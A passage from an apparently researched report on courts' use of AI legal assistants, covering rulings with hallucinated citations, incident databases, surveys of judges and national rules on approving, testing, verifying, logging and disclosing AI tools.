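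| Insolvency case, Mumbai | Tribunal's own research, tool unknown | Tribunal and appeal tribunal did not look up the cases | Company director's lawyer | 22 months |
| Shahid v. Esaam, Georgia | Husband's lawyer, tool unknown | Trial judge did not look up the cases | Wife | More than 11 months |

One of the five rulings involved ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and another involved Perplexity, which searches the web rather than a judgment database. In two more, the court used a tool that nobody has named. In the fifth, the false cases came from a party's filings. The three American cases from 2026 bring the total to eight rulings, about half of which repeated errors from the parties' filings.

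None of the eight cases is known to involve an assistant that a court built or bought for its judges. This is only weak evidence that such assistants are safer, because far fewer judges have had access to them than to ChatGPT, and the assistants' typical errors are harder to notice than invented case law.

The reports also rarely show whether the AI error changed the outcome. Neals reached the same outcome without the false material, and Wingate maintained that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning. The appeal court in *Shahid* and India's Supreme Court in the insolvency case sent the disputes back without deciding who should win.

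### Who finds the errors

In all five cases, the losing side found the errors. It had a reason to look and knew the case file well. The CorMedix defendants, for example, were well placed to notice statements attributed to them that they had never made. The two federal judges could correct their rulings within weeks because the lawyers complained directly to them, while in the other three cases the losing side had to appeal.

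When a filing cites a false case, the opponent can look it up before the judge rules, but often doesn't. In *Campos and Munoz*, a 2026 California dispute over a dog, the judge issued an order based partly on invented case law before anyone noticed, according to *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* by the law firm AALRR. When the error comes from the court's own research, the parties can't catch it before the ruling, because that is where they first see the citation.

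Most of the Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied had no opposing party to check the citations, so a false one could easily remain in the judgment permanently. Appeal judges don't reliably catch such errors either. The Indian appeal tribunal repeated six false or misquoted precedents in its own ruling.

Judges catch some errors before they rule. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling part of a federal case in California, found some of a law firm's citations unverifiable and admitted he had "almost" put them in an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). The public knows about this near miss only because Wilner wrote about it.

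Misread cases are much harder to find than invented ones. Above the Law's *Court’s Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination* (2025) describes an order that quoted an earlier opinion to support a view the earlier judge had rejected. The quoted words were real, but they described a party's argument. Software that checks whether a case exists and whether a quotation is accurate would not flag this citation. Nobody has confirmed that AI caused the mistake, and people also misread cases without AI, so an error like this may never be counted as an AI error.

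The public record can be misleading when some errors are noticed more often than others. Suppose that among 10,000 rulings, 50 cite a case that does not exist and 500 misread a real one. If someone notices 60 percent of the invented cases and 4 percent of the misreadings, the public record will contain 30 invented cases and 20 misreadings. Invented cases would seem more common, although misreadings were ten times as frequent.

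### What Charlotin's database counts

The largest collection of such incidents is a database by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls their inclusion a judgment call.

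The collection held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,398 by May 8, 2026, and Charlotin reported 1,522 on May 30. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them American.

These counts work out to a little under 2 decisions a day in 2025 and between 5 and 6 new entries a day in 2026, with no clear rise between January and October. The number of incidents may have leveled off. But *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the database depends partly on cases that contributors send in, so the steady pace could also reflect how many they have time to report. Judges may also write less about false citations as these become routine.

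Very few entries concern judges. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers. The roughly 20 that name neither group include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. A few others, such as the California case *H.C. v. Contreras*, list both a lawyer and a judge. The small number doesn't show that judges make fewer errors with AI, because judges regularly check lawyers' filings, while a ruling usually gets a second look only if a party challenges it. If a judge quietly replaces a faulty order, there may also be no decision discussing AI for Charlotin to record.

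The entries can also change as a case develops. In early May, Charlotin listed all six precedents in the Indian insolvency case as fabricated, based on allegations that the Supreme Court was still examining. In July, the court checked the precedents itself and found that three were real judgments with invented paragraphs.

The database is a poor guide to which tools are safest, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each one. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. The Straits Times reports that the data suggests specialized tools are more reliable, which may be true, but these counts can't establish it.

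The same gap prevents anyone from calculating an error rate for rulings. The database does not record the total number of rulings that judges prepared with AI, with or without errors. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of rulings, whether or not anyone had complained. If 1 ruling in 200 contained a false citation, they would need to check about 600 rulings to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

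## Surveys of judges on use, training and checking

Surveys give some idea of how many judges use AI, whether they have had training and what they think of it. They provide much less information about how carefully judges check the output, and nobody knows how many rulings judges have prepared with AI.

### The survey of American federal judges

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges, excluding Supreme Court justices. They drew about 29 percent at random from each of four groups (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges) and emailed these 502 judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) quotes the team as saying it knew of no earlier random-sample study of federal judges' AI use.

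Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3 percent) responded. The response rate was highest among bankruptcy judges (33.7 percent) and lowest among appeals judges (11.8 percent). Only six appeals judges responded, too few to draw any conclusions about appeals courts.

More than 60 percent of the 112 judges had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4 percent) and ChatGPT (28.6 percent). Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges prefer suppliers they know and consider reliable. Access may matter as much as preference. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal courts. One judge in the survey wanted to use these companies' tools but did not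 yet have permission.

The share of judges who reported using AI also depends on the question. It was 62 percent on the question about tools and 49 percent on the later question about tasks, where the other 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work." Fifteen of the judges who chose that answer had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. The questionnaire did not define AI, so some judges may not count a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

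Judges used AI most often for legal research (30.0 percent), followed by reviewing documents (15.5 percent). Only two judges said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, and two said they used it to make decisions. More judges said their staff used AI for research (39.8 percent) than said they did so themselves.

Judges' rules for their staff vary widely:

| Policy on AI use in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
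|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
| No staff | 4.6% |

About a quarter of magistrate and district judges formally prohibit AI, compared with 6.7 percent of bankruptcy judges. But these survey answers only roughly indicate what staff may do. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks do legal research with Westlaw's AI. Another, who permits and encourages AI, does not let it write any part of an order.

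Just over 45 percent of judges said the court administration had provided no AI training, and another 15.7 percent were not sure. Most of those who knew training was offered had attended it, or about 29 percent of all respondents. Among district judges, 16.7 percent had attended. The question covered only training from the court administration, and some judges may have learned about AI elsewhere.

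The questionnaire did not ask whether judges check AI output, but several mentioned it in their comments. One judge requires independent verification of everything AI produces, and another would fire a clerk for citing a hallucinated case. A third, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, expected to miss invented citations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. The survey has no data on how often anyone follows the rules these judges described.

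### The South Korean survey

From October 6 to 16, 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court ran its first survey of judges about false citations in parties' filings, according to Segye Ilbo's *81% of Judges Have Encountered "Fake Precedents" Made by AI* (2026). Edaily reported that the court sent the survey to judges nationwide and 360 answered.

According to another Segye Ilbo report, 243 of the 360 judges (67.5 percent) had come across false citations produced by AI, and 196 of those 243 had seen a precedent that does not exist. The 81 percent in the headline is those 196 judges as a share of the 243, not of all 360. Separately, about 80 percent of judges who handle civil, family and administrative cases had come across a false citation of some kind.

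| What judges had seen in filings | Judges | Share of the 243 | Share of all 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent that does not exist | 196 | 80.7% | 54.4% |
| Real precedent with false or distorted content | 159 | 65.4% | 44.2% |
| False or nonexistent statute | 41 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| False article or other publication | 10 | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Nearly as many judges in this table have seen distorted precedents as invented ones, even though distortions are harder to notice. Distortions may well be the more common problem. The table can't show whether they are, because it counts judges rather than filings, so a judge who has seen one false citation in ten years counts the same as a judge who sees one every week.

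Of the judges surveyed, 164 reported false citations from litigants themselves and 136 from lawyers. The Korea Times' *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026) mistakenly reports that the 164 judges had cited false precedents themselves. In one case, a party filed an entire fake judgment in the Supreme Court's format. Other filings still contained the party's conversation with the AI or notes on litigation strategy.

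Hong's *Eight in Ten Judges Have Seen False AI Precedents Cited* reports that 91.7 percent of the judges wanted new measures against false citations, and 64.8 percent of those called them "very necessary." The main options drew similar support, with 61.4 percent favoring a legal basis for fines, 61.1 percent a duty to verify cited precedents, 60.6 percent a duty to disclose AI use, and 55.4 percent disciplinary referrals and similar sanctions for lawyers. Financial News' *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs* (2026) reports that in March, before the survey, a court task force had proposed that anyone who submits unverified AI falsehoods could have to pay the full costs of the case.

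All these measures are aimed at parties and their lawyers. The reported results do not cover errors in the courts' own trial-support system, which judges had been using since February, or how judges check its answers.

### Surveys that asked about checking

*Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports surveys of judges and court staff at the start and end of a 50-hour course on AI, which they took in the first half of 2024. At the start, 1,391 people answered, about a third of them judges or magistrates, and 824 answered at the end. The share who said they used a chatbot's answers without any verification or correction fell from 4 percent to 1 percent.

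The 99 percent figure does not mean that people checked 99 percent of the answers, because someone who checks one answer in ten, or who confirms that a case exists without reading it, could honestly claim to verify them. At the start, 56 percent of women and 50 percent of men chose another option, which was to use the answer to understand the issue and then write their own text. A judge can do that without opening any sources, and so may repeat a false statement in their own words.

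The share of participants who said they verified and corrected AI answers had risen by 11 percentage points by the end of the course. This may be a real improvement, but the course taught good practice, so participants knew which response their teachers hoped for. About 40 percent fewer people completed the second survey, and Gutiérrez and Peralta could not match the two sets of responses, so the share may have risen because more careful participants were more likely to stay.

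The share using chatbots for work also rose, from 26 to 44 percent. The most common purpose was searching for case law, at 59 percent, and most users had free versions. Courts that offer training should therefore expect more AI use along with any gain in caution.

The Colombian questionnaire followed one that UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, had used in 2023. UNESCO's survey reached 563 people in 96 countries, including judges, prosecutors and lawyers. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that the two surveys got similar answers about checking. In its draft guidelines for courts, UNESCO (2024) reports that 44 percent of its respondents had used AI for work and only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. These figures are too old to describe current use, though UNDP, the United Nations development agency, was still citing them in June 2026.

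Brazil's National Council of Justice surveyed the country's courts in mid-2024 for its report *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024). Gutiérrez and Peralta report that 1,681 magistrates responded, about 9 percent of those invited, and that 15 percent of magistrates used generative AI to search for case law. The main obstacles to using it were lack of knowledge (51.9 percent) and distrust of the results (32.6 percent).

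According to a Brazilian report described by Justen (2026), users' awareness of AI's limitations is a good sign because it suggests they are more likely to review the output. That is a reasonable guess, but a judge who knows that chatbots invent cases may still skip the review when busy.

The next table compares what the surveys asked, as far as their published results show.

| Survey | Respondents | AI use | Training | Checking AI output |
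|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2025 | 112 federal judges | How often, which tools and which tasks | Whether the court administration had provided any | No question |
| South Korea, October 2026 | 360 judges | No result reported | No result reported | Support for a duty to verify cited precedents |
| Colombia, 2024 (course) | 1,391 judges and staff, then 824 | How often and which tasks | Training in using AI | What users do with a chatbot's answer |
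| UNESCO, 2023 | 563 judges, lawyers and others | How often and which tasks | Whether their organization had given guidelines or training | What users do with a chatbot's answer |
| Brazil, 2024 | 1,681 magistrates, plus court staff | Which tasks | Whether training would be appropriate | No result reported |

A better question would ask judges for how many of the last ten AI answers they relied on they had read every cited source. Judges might misremember, but their answers would all describe the same kind of checking.

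Even the answers to this question can't show the tool's error rate, because judges can report only the errors they notice. The error reports that Vietnam's courts collect have the same limitation.

### Who chooses to answer

For NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but they were included because they were early adopters. The interviews can therefore help show what such judges do with AI, but not how many judges use it.

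A random sample only partly solves this problem, because judges still decide whether to respond. In the American survey, 390 of the 502 did not. The true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of those 390 had ever used AI at work, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but if the judges who did not respond were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, the share would be about 38 percent instead of 62.

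The margin of error that Jaitley and colleagues give, up to 9 percentage points either way, covers only chance variation in which judges were sampled, not this uncertainty. The response rate is normal for judges. ENCJ, a European network of judicial councils, set a target of 20 percent for its 2025 survey of judges in 30 countries.

Jaitley and colleagues point out that the bias could go either way, because interest in AI may have led some users to respond while fear of exposure may have kept other users away. One small sign that non-users are underrepresented is that four judges answered only by email, to say that they did not use AI in their work. The researchers counted them, but other non-users may have seen no reason to write.

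In the South Korean survey, nonresponse bias more likely inflates the result than lowers it, because judges who have encountered fake precedents have more reason to answer a survey about them. If those judges were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share of judges who have encountered false AI citations would be about 51 percent rather than 67.5 percent.

### Reasons to under-report

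The American survey went out less than two months after Judges Neals and Wingate had confirmed that AI was used in rulings they had withdrawn. One respondent wrote that publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations would be a reason to seriously consider resigning. Judges who had used AI carelessly had little to gain from admitting it. The researchers promised confidentiality, but the questionnaire required an email address, so judges could not answer anonymously.

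The figures on staff are even less reliable, because judges answered for their clerks and some said they did not know. Clerks who could lose their jobs for using AI have good reason to hide it, and the intern in the CorMedix case had told nobody. The true share of judges whose staff do not use AI is probably lower than the 45 percent who said so.

Judges who under-report their use of AI may also exaggerate how much they check its output, since they know they are supposed to check. Both errors make the risk look smaller than it is.

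Researchers have a method for sensitive questions called randomized response. Each judge privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing about the individual. If *p* is the share of judges who have, for example, issued a ruling without checking its AI-supplied citations, the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$
\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=2\lambda-1
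$$

If 67 of 112 judges answered "yes," the estimate would be about 20 percent. But the coin adds so much noise that the margin of error would be 18 percentage points either way with 112 judges, and still about 6 with 1,000. The method therefore suits a survey of a whole country's judges better than a small sample.

Usage logs, like those from the trial in Pakistan, record how judges use a court's own tool, so researchers don't have to rely on judges to report it honestly. But the logs don't include what a judge asks ChatGPT on a private phone.

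## Rules for supervising the tools before and during use

Rules and guidance on AI legal assistants differ widely in legal force. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a statute. California's Rule 10.430 and Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice bind the courts they cover. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, the U.S. federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025, and UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts are advisory. India's Supreme Court opened draft regulations for comment in June 2026, and Russia's Supreme Court approved a national plan in September. Most of these texts call for judges to check what the tool writes, but few require anyone to show that the tool works before judges use it.

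### Approval of tools

India's draft regulations would let a court use AI for legal research, summaries or translation only with written approval, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. The approval would come from a new national body at the Supreme Court or from the AI committee of the High Court or tribunal concerned. Each High Court's chief justice would decide when the regulations take effect in that court and the courts below it.

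Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court's proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean* reports that the draft also contains a "presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption," which could push a committee with little evidence toward approval. But in matters affecting legal rights or personal liberty, the draft bans systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. Nearly every court case affects someone's legal rights, and nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers. Read literally, the ban would rule out the research assistants that the draft permits elsewhere, so the final text needs to define "unexplainable."

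The AI Act relies on the supplier, instead of a court committee, to check the tool. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This description fits nearly all the assistants that courts have tried. The supplier assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database, and no outside body has to approve it first. Exemptions include tools that only improve work a person has already finished, such as a program that corrects the grammar of a judgment. Another exemption covers "preparatory" tasks. A supplier could argue that it applies to legal research, but the argument looks weak because Annex III explicitly lists research.

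Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments also clarify the scope of the grace period for older systems. Under the Act's 2024 text, a system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court that wants the Act's protections sooner has to write them into its contract.

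Brazil's resolution also sorts systems by risk but uses different criteria. A tool that generates conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk, while one that produces supporting text for a ruling is low-risk if the judge instructs it and supervises the final version. The same drafting assistant could therefore be high-risk in Portugal and low-risk in Brazil. Brazil's classification depends on how the judge uses the tool, which is hard to know in advance. In Pakistan, for example, judges used JudgeGPT both to polish their own text and to ask how they should decide a case.

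Each California court must either ban generative AI or have a policy for its use, but no state body has to approve particular products. In England and Wales, the guidance lets individual judges decide whether to use AI.

### Testing

The AI Act has the most demanding rules on testing. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance and state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify the unit of measurement, so a supplier could report only the claim-level error rate and leave out the higher answer-level rate.

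| Text | Status | What it requires about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Statute, with high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 | Supplier tests the system and states its accuracy |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Binding | Impact assessment and audits of high-risk systems |
| India, draft regulations | Draft, open for comment until July 15, 2026 | Approval before use, annual audits, verification of output |
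| Russia, AI plan | Approved plan, not procedural law | Assessment of a pilot before expansion, verification by the judge |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advice | Courts assess systems before adopting them and audit them later |
| California, Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80 | Binding rule, advisory standard | Users take reasonable steps to verify output |
| U.S. federal interim guidance | Advice | Users independently verify all output |
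| England and Wales, judicial guidance | Advice | Judges check accuracy before relying on output |
| Pakistan, Supreme Court judgment | Judgment that calls for national guidelines | Judges verify all references |

The texts in the first five rows call for some evidence about the tool itself, while those in the last four rely on the user's care. However, an audit or impact assessment can cover security, privacy and bias without having a lawyer grade the tool's answers for accuracy. India's draft directs courts to seek out tools that "demonstrably" improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. A fast tool could reduce delays and make administration more efficient even if it often misses the controlling authority.

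Pakistan's Supreme Court had no error rate for JudgeGPT when it discussed the tool in April 2025, in a judgment Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah wrote in a rent dispute. According to Abbasi's *Pakistan's top court urges AI guidelines to improve judicial efficiency*, the judgment cites a 58 percent hallucination rate for GPT-4. Dahl and colleagues measured the same rate for GPT-4 without a database, so the figure is a poor guide to the reliability of a tool that searches Pakistani judgments.

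Russia's timetable leaves little time for its planned assessment. The courts are to run a pilot in the first quarter of 2027, assess the results with special metrics before expanding, and give every court access in the second quarter, according to CNews' *In Three Years, AI Will Prepare Court Rulings in Russia* (2026). If the pilot found a serious problem, the developers would have at most a few months to correct it and test again. In Kommersant's *The Supreme Court Bets on Digital*, Andrei Kashanin, a legal researcher at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, suggested that courts start more slowly by first trying the tools on minor cases in simplified proceedings, where a mistake does relatively little harm.

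### Training

Under the AI Act, a court that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system to enable these people to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. This list could serve as a syllabus for their training.

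India's draft rules call for regular training of judges, lawyers and court staff, according to Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*. Brazil's resolution makes training a condition for judges who use a commercial AI tool under their own contract. The Council of Europe's CEPEJ adopted a *Model Technology Training Programme for Judges* (2026) in June.

Russia's judicial university gives judges practical exercises, according to Ilyukhin (2026) in *Krasnov Says AI Must Not Replace a Judge's Discretion*. In one, a party submits a video created or altered with AI, and the judge has to work out what needs checking. A similar exercise on AI legal assistants would give judges ten answers, some citing a real case for something that isn't in it. Recording which answers each judge accepts would help show whether that judge has learned to catch such errors, which attendance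 figures can't do.

### Verification by the judge

Nearly every text requires or recommends verifying AI output, but some are stricter than others. Pakistan's Supreme Court tells judges to "trust-but-verify" and to check all references. Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025) reports that judges must always verify AI output. The U.S. interim guidance recommends independently verifying everything AI produces and being particularly careful with novel legal questions.

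In California, the duty to check AI output depends on the user's role. Under Rule 10.430, a court's policy must require staff, and judges doing work other than deciding cases, to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors. Standard 10.80 gives similar advice to judges deciding cases, but it is not binding. The binding rule therefore covers a clerk's research memo and a judge's administrative email, but not the judge's own use of AI in a ruling. California probably chose this division to protect judges' independence in deciding cases, but it means the weaker duty applies where an error does the most harm.

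India's draft makes officers nominated by the court responsible for supervising and verifying AI use. A second person is less likely to share the first one's assumptions. But the officer would need legal skill and time, and a judge who assumes the officer has checked everything could become less careful. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric systems that identify people, not for legal assistants.

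The guidance for England and Wales describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify independently. This advice is useful because it distinguishes using AI to summarize a judgment the judge has read from using it to answer a question on an unfamiliar area of law.

A duty to verify all AI output is hardest to follow in the overloaded courts that most want the tools. CNews reports that Sergei Pashin, a retired Russian federal judge, told the news outlet RBC that rechecking the output would become "additional work" and take more time. Klerk's *New Concept for Introducing AI into the Judicial System* states that Russian courts of first instance heard about 42 million cases in 2024, while the commercial courts lacked about 29 percent of their judges.

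### Reasons for rejecting a recommendation

Most of these rules bar judges from relying on the AI's answer until it has passed a check. Russia's plan would also require judges to give reasons for rejecting an AI recommendation. Kommersant lists this requirement among the plan's measures against the risks of AI, alongside mandatory verification, closed networks and training.

The exact reach of this duty is unclear. mosregtoday.ru's *Supreme Court Approves Concept* reports that using AI recommendations will remain voluntary. Both reports could be accurate if judges are free to ignore the tool but must explain why they reject a recommendation already on record. Press accounts also do not specify whether the reasons would go into the public ruling or an internal file. Klerk's *AI Will Start Reading Lawsuits and Drafting Decisions* notes that safeguards such as a party's right to contest AI conclusions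 appear in the plan's risk matrix and are not yet procedural law. The duty to give reasons probably has the same status, since it is also meant to reduce risk.

Such a duty makes agreement cheaper than disagreement. Suppose a judge thinks a recommendation has probability *q* of being wrong and counts any wrong decision as a loss of 1. Following the recommendation has an expected loss of *q*. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, plus *c*, the effort and professional risk of writing down the reasons. The judge will reject it only if

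$$
q>\frac{1+c}{2}
$$

Without the duty, *c* is zero and the judge rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold rises to 60 percent, so a judge who is 55 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it. Requiring equally demanding reasons for accepting a recommendation would return the threshold to 50 percent but add paperwork. The labeling experiment on automation bias suggests that extra work of this kind does discourage corrections.

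There are good arguments for asking judges to explain why they disagree with the tool. Judges already have to explain their rulings, and a judge who departs from settled case law often has to say why. Writing down the reasons might stop a judge from dismissing a correct warning, as some law students in the Los Angeles experiment apparently did. The explanations would also show developers where the tool fails. But developers could collect them through a voluntary, confidential form, without making each disagreement part of a judge's official record.

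This duty puts judges' independence at risk when combined with the rest of the plan. The system would warn judges when a draft departs from the Supreme Court's established practice, according to obzor-gazet.ru's *Supreme Court Approves AI Concept* (2026). Klerk's *Expert Explains Why an AI Error Won't Help Overturn a Court Decision* reports that the four language models in testing learn from the Supreme Court's legal positions and from leading decisions. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore have to justify departing from the Supreme Court's views, in a system that the Supreme Court runs. A federal law that took effect on September 4, 2026, one day after the Supreme Court approved the plan, also gives that court's explanations a guiding character, though Lidings' *Law on the Guiding Nature of the Explanations of the Supreme Court* (2026) notes that this is not fundamentally new.

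The warnings are useful because they are one of the few safeguards in these texts against omitted authorities. A judge who overlooked a controlling Supreme Court ruling would learn of it before signing. The tool could do this by showing the ruling, without requiring the judge to answer its recommendation in writing.

The plan's numerical targets add to the pressure. By 2030, Russian courts are to prepare 30 to 50 percent of draft procedural documents with AI, and judges are to approve at least 80 percent of those drafts without substantial edits. If courts meet both targets, at least 24 to 40 percent of all such documents would be AI drafts that judges left largely unchanged. Courts could meet the approval target because the drafts are good or because judges have stopped reading them closely.

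In its plan, Russia's Supreme Court rates hallucinations as highly probable and a loss of judicial independence or initiative as moderately probable, Kommersant reports. The plan would also ban AI profiles of individual judges, which could limit the use of rejection records against them. Igor Krasnov, who heads the court, said in October that AI should save judges time without replacing their discretion, and that judges must be able to disagree with the AI professionally and with reasons.

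Ukraine is much more restrictive. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Justice* (Bernaziuk, 2026), Article 16 of its Code of Judicial Ethics permits judges to use AI only if the use does not affect their independence or impartiality, does not concern the assessment of evidence or the decision-making process, and does not break the law. An AI recommendation on the outcome would seem to fall outside those limits, and on a strict reading even legal research could. The AI Act lies between the two. It allows AI to assist with decisions but requires that the person overseeing a system be able to disregard its output, and Article 14 does not require an explanation.

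A court can lose independence of thought even if nobody has to justify disagreeing with an AI tool. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) warns in the AI charter it adopted on January 26, 2026, that excessive trust in the technology could make case law stagnate, reduce attention to other legal systems and help certain legal cultures dominate. A tool trained on past rulings tends to repeat the majority view, and new legal arguments usually start as minority views.

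### Confidentiality

California's rule requires court policies to ban entering confidential, personal or other nonpublic information into public AI systems. Under the English guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. Under either, a judge could still ask a public chatbot an abstract question about the law, but unusual facts in the question can identify a case even without names.

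Russia's plan goes further by banning public AI services for court tasks, regardless of what the judge types, and requiring a closed network that uses domestic technology. JudgeGPT, which sends judges' questions to an American company's model, could not operate under such a rule. Ruslan Dolotov, a defense lawyer quoted by CNews, argues that developers of closed systems need real criminal files to train the models, although many of those files are secret or come from closed hearings. A language model can sometimes reproduce its training text, so confidential files could leak from one case into another even if no outsider enters the network.

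A court that bans chatbots also needs to provide a usable alternative. The intern in the CorMedix case used ChatGPT despite a chambers ban. If a court's approved tool is much worse than a commercial chatbot, some employees will use the chatbot on a private phone, where the court cannot protect the data or log the questions.

### Logging

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the court using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. This minimum is too short for many disputes. The faulty rulings from Georgia and Mumbai stood for much longer, and a court that deleted its logs after six months could not have found out how the false citations got in.

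Brazil's resolution requires the court's internal system to record automatically when generative AI helped write a judicial decision, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Russia's plan requires a record of every interaction with AI. India's draft calls for registers of AI systems and databases of incidents. These would show what tools a court has and what went wrong, but not what a judge asked before a particular ruling. Draft rules for the staff of Ukraine's Supreme Court cover how AI systems are recorded, approved and audited and how incidents are handled, according to Constitutionalist's *Draft for Professional and Public Discussion* (2026).

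Detailed logs can also threaten judicial independence. They may show that a judge asked the AI first for reasons to convict and then for reasons to acquit, which is a sensible way to test a case but could look like bias or indecision. Rules about who can see the logs therefore matter as much as the duty to keep them. An auditor studying error rates can use a random sample with judges' names removed, and a court could restrict access to logs that identify judges unless someone specifically alleges that a false statement in a ruling came from AI.

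### Disclosure to the parties

The rules disagree most about what a court must tell the parties.

| Text | What the parties learn |
|---|---|
| India's draft | That AI "materially assisted" the court in case management, document analysis or judicial administration |
| Russia's plan | That the court used AI, with a right to contest its conclusions, but no procedure yet |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | That a high-risk system assists in decisions about them, if they are natural persons |
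| Brazil's resolution | Whatever the judge chooses to mention in the decision |
| California's rule and standard | A label on public material made entirely by AI; judges deciding cases should consider disclosure |
| U.S. interim guidance | Users should consider whether to disclose |
| England and Wales | No general duty for judges to describe their research or preparation |

Supporters of disclosure want parties to be able to respond to anything that may influence the judge. Elena Avakyan, an adviser to Russia's Federal Chamber of Lawyers, argues in www1.ru's *AI may be allowed in Russian courts* (2026) that each participant must be able to see what the AI generated at the court's request, so that they can object to the "electronic advisor" as well as to their opponent. In the two Indian cases with invented precedents, the losing side had no chance to object to the AI's output before the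 ruling.

Opponents of disclosure compare the tool to a law clerk. Parties do not normally see a clerk's memo or first draft, and the judge takes responsibility for the result. The English guidance applies the same principle to AI, saying that judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Secrecy lets a judge try out an argument and drop it. Disclosure could also lead parties to appeal over the tool instead of the ruling, and a broad duty to disclose would cover trivial uses such as spell-checking.

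The comparison between an AI tool and a clerk is sound for tasks the judge fully controls, such as improving the grammar of a finished ruling, but it is weaker for research and drafting. A clerk's mistake usually affects one judge's cases, but a flaw in a shared tool can affect thousands of rulings in the same way, and no single party can see the pattern. A clerk also works only for the court, while the outside supplier that builds an AI tool may have other interests. In India, a government agency developed LegRAA, and the government is a party to many cases. Both differences justify telling the public which tools a court uses, how they work and how accurate they are, but they are not strong reasons to publish every prompt.

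A court could protect the right to object by disclosing its legal sources instead of its use of the tool. France's code of civil procedure already forbids judges to base a decision on a legal ground they raised themselves unless they first invite the parties' comments. If courts applied the same principle to every important authority that neither side had cited, the parties could look it up before the ruling and point out any later decision that overruled it. Such a rule would cover a clerk's errors as well as a machine's, and nobody would need to decide how much AI assistance is "material." It would take time, though, and it would not help when a party has no lawyer or when a draft misstates a case that both sides already know. The case for disclosing the AI's role as well is stronger if it suggested the outcome or supplied the reasons.

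The existing duties leave large gaps. India's list does not expressly mention legal research or the drafting of rulings, so it is unclear whether a judge would have to disclose either. Financial Express' *Supreme Court's AI framework explained* describes the duty as applying only when AI significantly influences those same three functions. Lawyers and litigants would have a much stricter duty to declare any AI use in preparing a filing. In California, the mandatory label applies only to work that consists entirely of AI output, so one sentence written by a person could remove the need for it. The AI Act's notice goes to natural persons, so a company in a commercial dispute would not be entitled to it.

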